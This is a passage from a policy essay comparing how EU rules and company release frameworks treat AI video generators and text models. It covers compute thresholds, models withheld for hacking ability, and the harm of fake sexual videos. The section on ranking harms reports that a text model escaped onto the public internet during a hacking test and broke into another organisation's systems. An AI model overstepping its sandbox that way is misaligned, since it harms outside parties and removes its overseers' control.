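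### How European rules count video generators

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose AI if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission excludes models limited to narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or enlarging images, and treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality.

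The stricter duties begin at 100 times the first threshold. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six for every parameter and every token of training data. For a video model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Movie Gen's, and an assumed 200,000 tokens per clip, the two thresholds correspond to

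10²³ / (6 × 30 billion × 200,000) ≈ 2.8 million clips

and

10²⁵ / (6 × 30 billion × 200,000) ≈ 280 million clips

counting a clip again each time the model trains on it. The rule underestimates the work for long clips, so a real model would need fewer. A large video generator could easily pass the first threshold and might pass the second.

Neither number measures how much a model could hurt someone. A small model that animates photographs convincingly may be more useful for sexual abuse than a huge one that makes only landscapes. The EU addresses that danger more directly with a separate ban on systems that lack adequate safeguards against intimate imagery.

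### Text models held back in 2026

In 2022, Google withheld Imagen Video, which was partly built on a text model whose weights Google had already published. By 2026, some of the strictest release decisions applied to text models. In April of that year, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model for text and code, because of a sharp increase in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

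In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It was less sure how much the model helped people find new flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

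Video generators faced no comparable restriction. On 8 April, Google DeepMind published the model card for Veo 3.1 Lite, which can make a video with sound from a photograph. In July, MiniMax published the weights of its video generator H3, which was then far ahead of earlier open models.

The Chinese company Moonshot chose to alter a text model rather than withhold it. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cost the new one about a sixth of its improvement:

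(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It had accepted a weaker product for the sake of safety, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

In these cases, developers restricted models because of particular abilities, especially hacking, which depends on writing and running code. This does not mean that developers had come to see all text models as more dangerous than video models. Meta, for example, published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October after finding that it met the company's release thresholds.

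### Ranking harms by scale

One defence of the frameworks is that companies should take most care over dangers that could kill thousands. OpenAI gives this reason for its high threshold and notes that its other safeguards cover less severe harms. A text model that can use a computer may also cause damage without anyone intending it. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) described how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the public internet during a hacking test and broke into another organisation's systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration. A video generator that only returns clips could not have done this.

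Critics can reply that the frameworks include no release test for harm to individuals. The table checks fake sexual videos of real people against OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk. The last column is an interpretation, not OpenAI's own assessment.

| Criterion | Meaning | Fake sexual videos |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A clear path leads from the ability to severe harm | The path to serious harm for individuals is well known |
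| Measurable | Tests can track the danger | Largely met, since researchers can test related abilities lawfully |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Unclear, because the victims are hurt in separate cases |
| Net new | People could not do the same with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost | Partly met, since older tools existed but took more skill |
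| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate or cannot be repaired | Met, since copies can circulate for years |

Severity is the main obstacle to applying these rules to video models, and it depends on how a company adds up harm. Under its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI counts risks such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Forty frauds as large as the one against Arup would also cost $1 billion, but they would not meet that test because they would be separate incidents. Grok generated more than a million sexualised images of women, which likewise caused nothing resembling a single catastrophe.

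Ranking harms by scale is reasonable, but it does not explain why only the largest should have a threshold. A developer could promise, for example, not to let users animate photographs until independent testers, using pictures of consenting adults, had failed in a stated share of their attempts to make sexual videos. Outsiders could check whether the developer had kept that promise, which they could not do with the vague conditions Google set for releasing Imagen Video. The developer could still put more effort into preventing its models from helping people make biological weapons.

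### Video models that simulate the world

OpenAI described Sora as a foundation for models that understand and simulate the real world, and considered that ability an important step towards artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the original Sora to GPT-1, the first and weakest of the company's GPT language models. GPT-1 could not have helped anyone break into a computer, but much later language models can, so Sora's harmlessness in 2024 is weak evidence that its distant successors will be harmless.

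Unlike an ordinary video generator, Google DeepMind's Genie responds to actions. The company announced Genie 3 in August 2025 as a limited research preview. A user describes a place in words and then moves through it while the model generates what comes into view, at 24 frames per second. An AI agent can take the user's place, and Google DeepMind tested Genie 3 with one of its own agents. In January 2026 the company opened a version called Project Genie to adults in the United States who subscribed to its most expensive AI plan.

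If a robot or an AI agent trained in a simulator like this, the greatest danger would come from what it learned to do. Existing frameworks could cover such a robot or agent. OpenAI's applies to agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and Meta counts robot control among the new outputs that may require a report.

The simulator itself would be harder to assess. If it helped researchers train better AI much faster, it could contribute to the risk covered by Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research. But the company expects such acceleration to come from several models working together, so testing the simulator alone might not reveal the risk.

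Genie 3 is not close to that point. It could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, and agents in that world had a limited range of actions. It also generates how a scene looks, which is of little use for designing a pathogen or attacking a computer network. OpenAI's reasons for clearing Sora in 2024 therefore still mostly apply to Genie 3, except that Genie 3 can already be used to train autonomous agents. A developer that trains agents in a simulator should test the two together.
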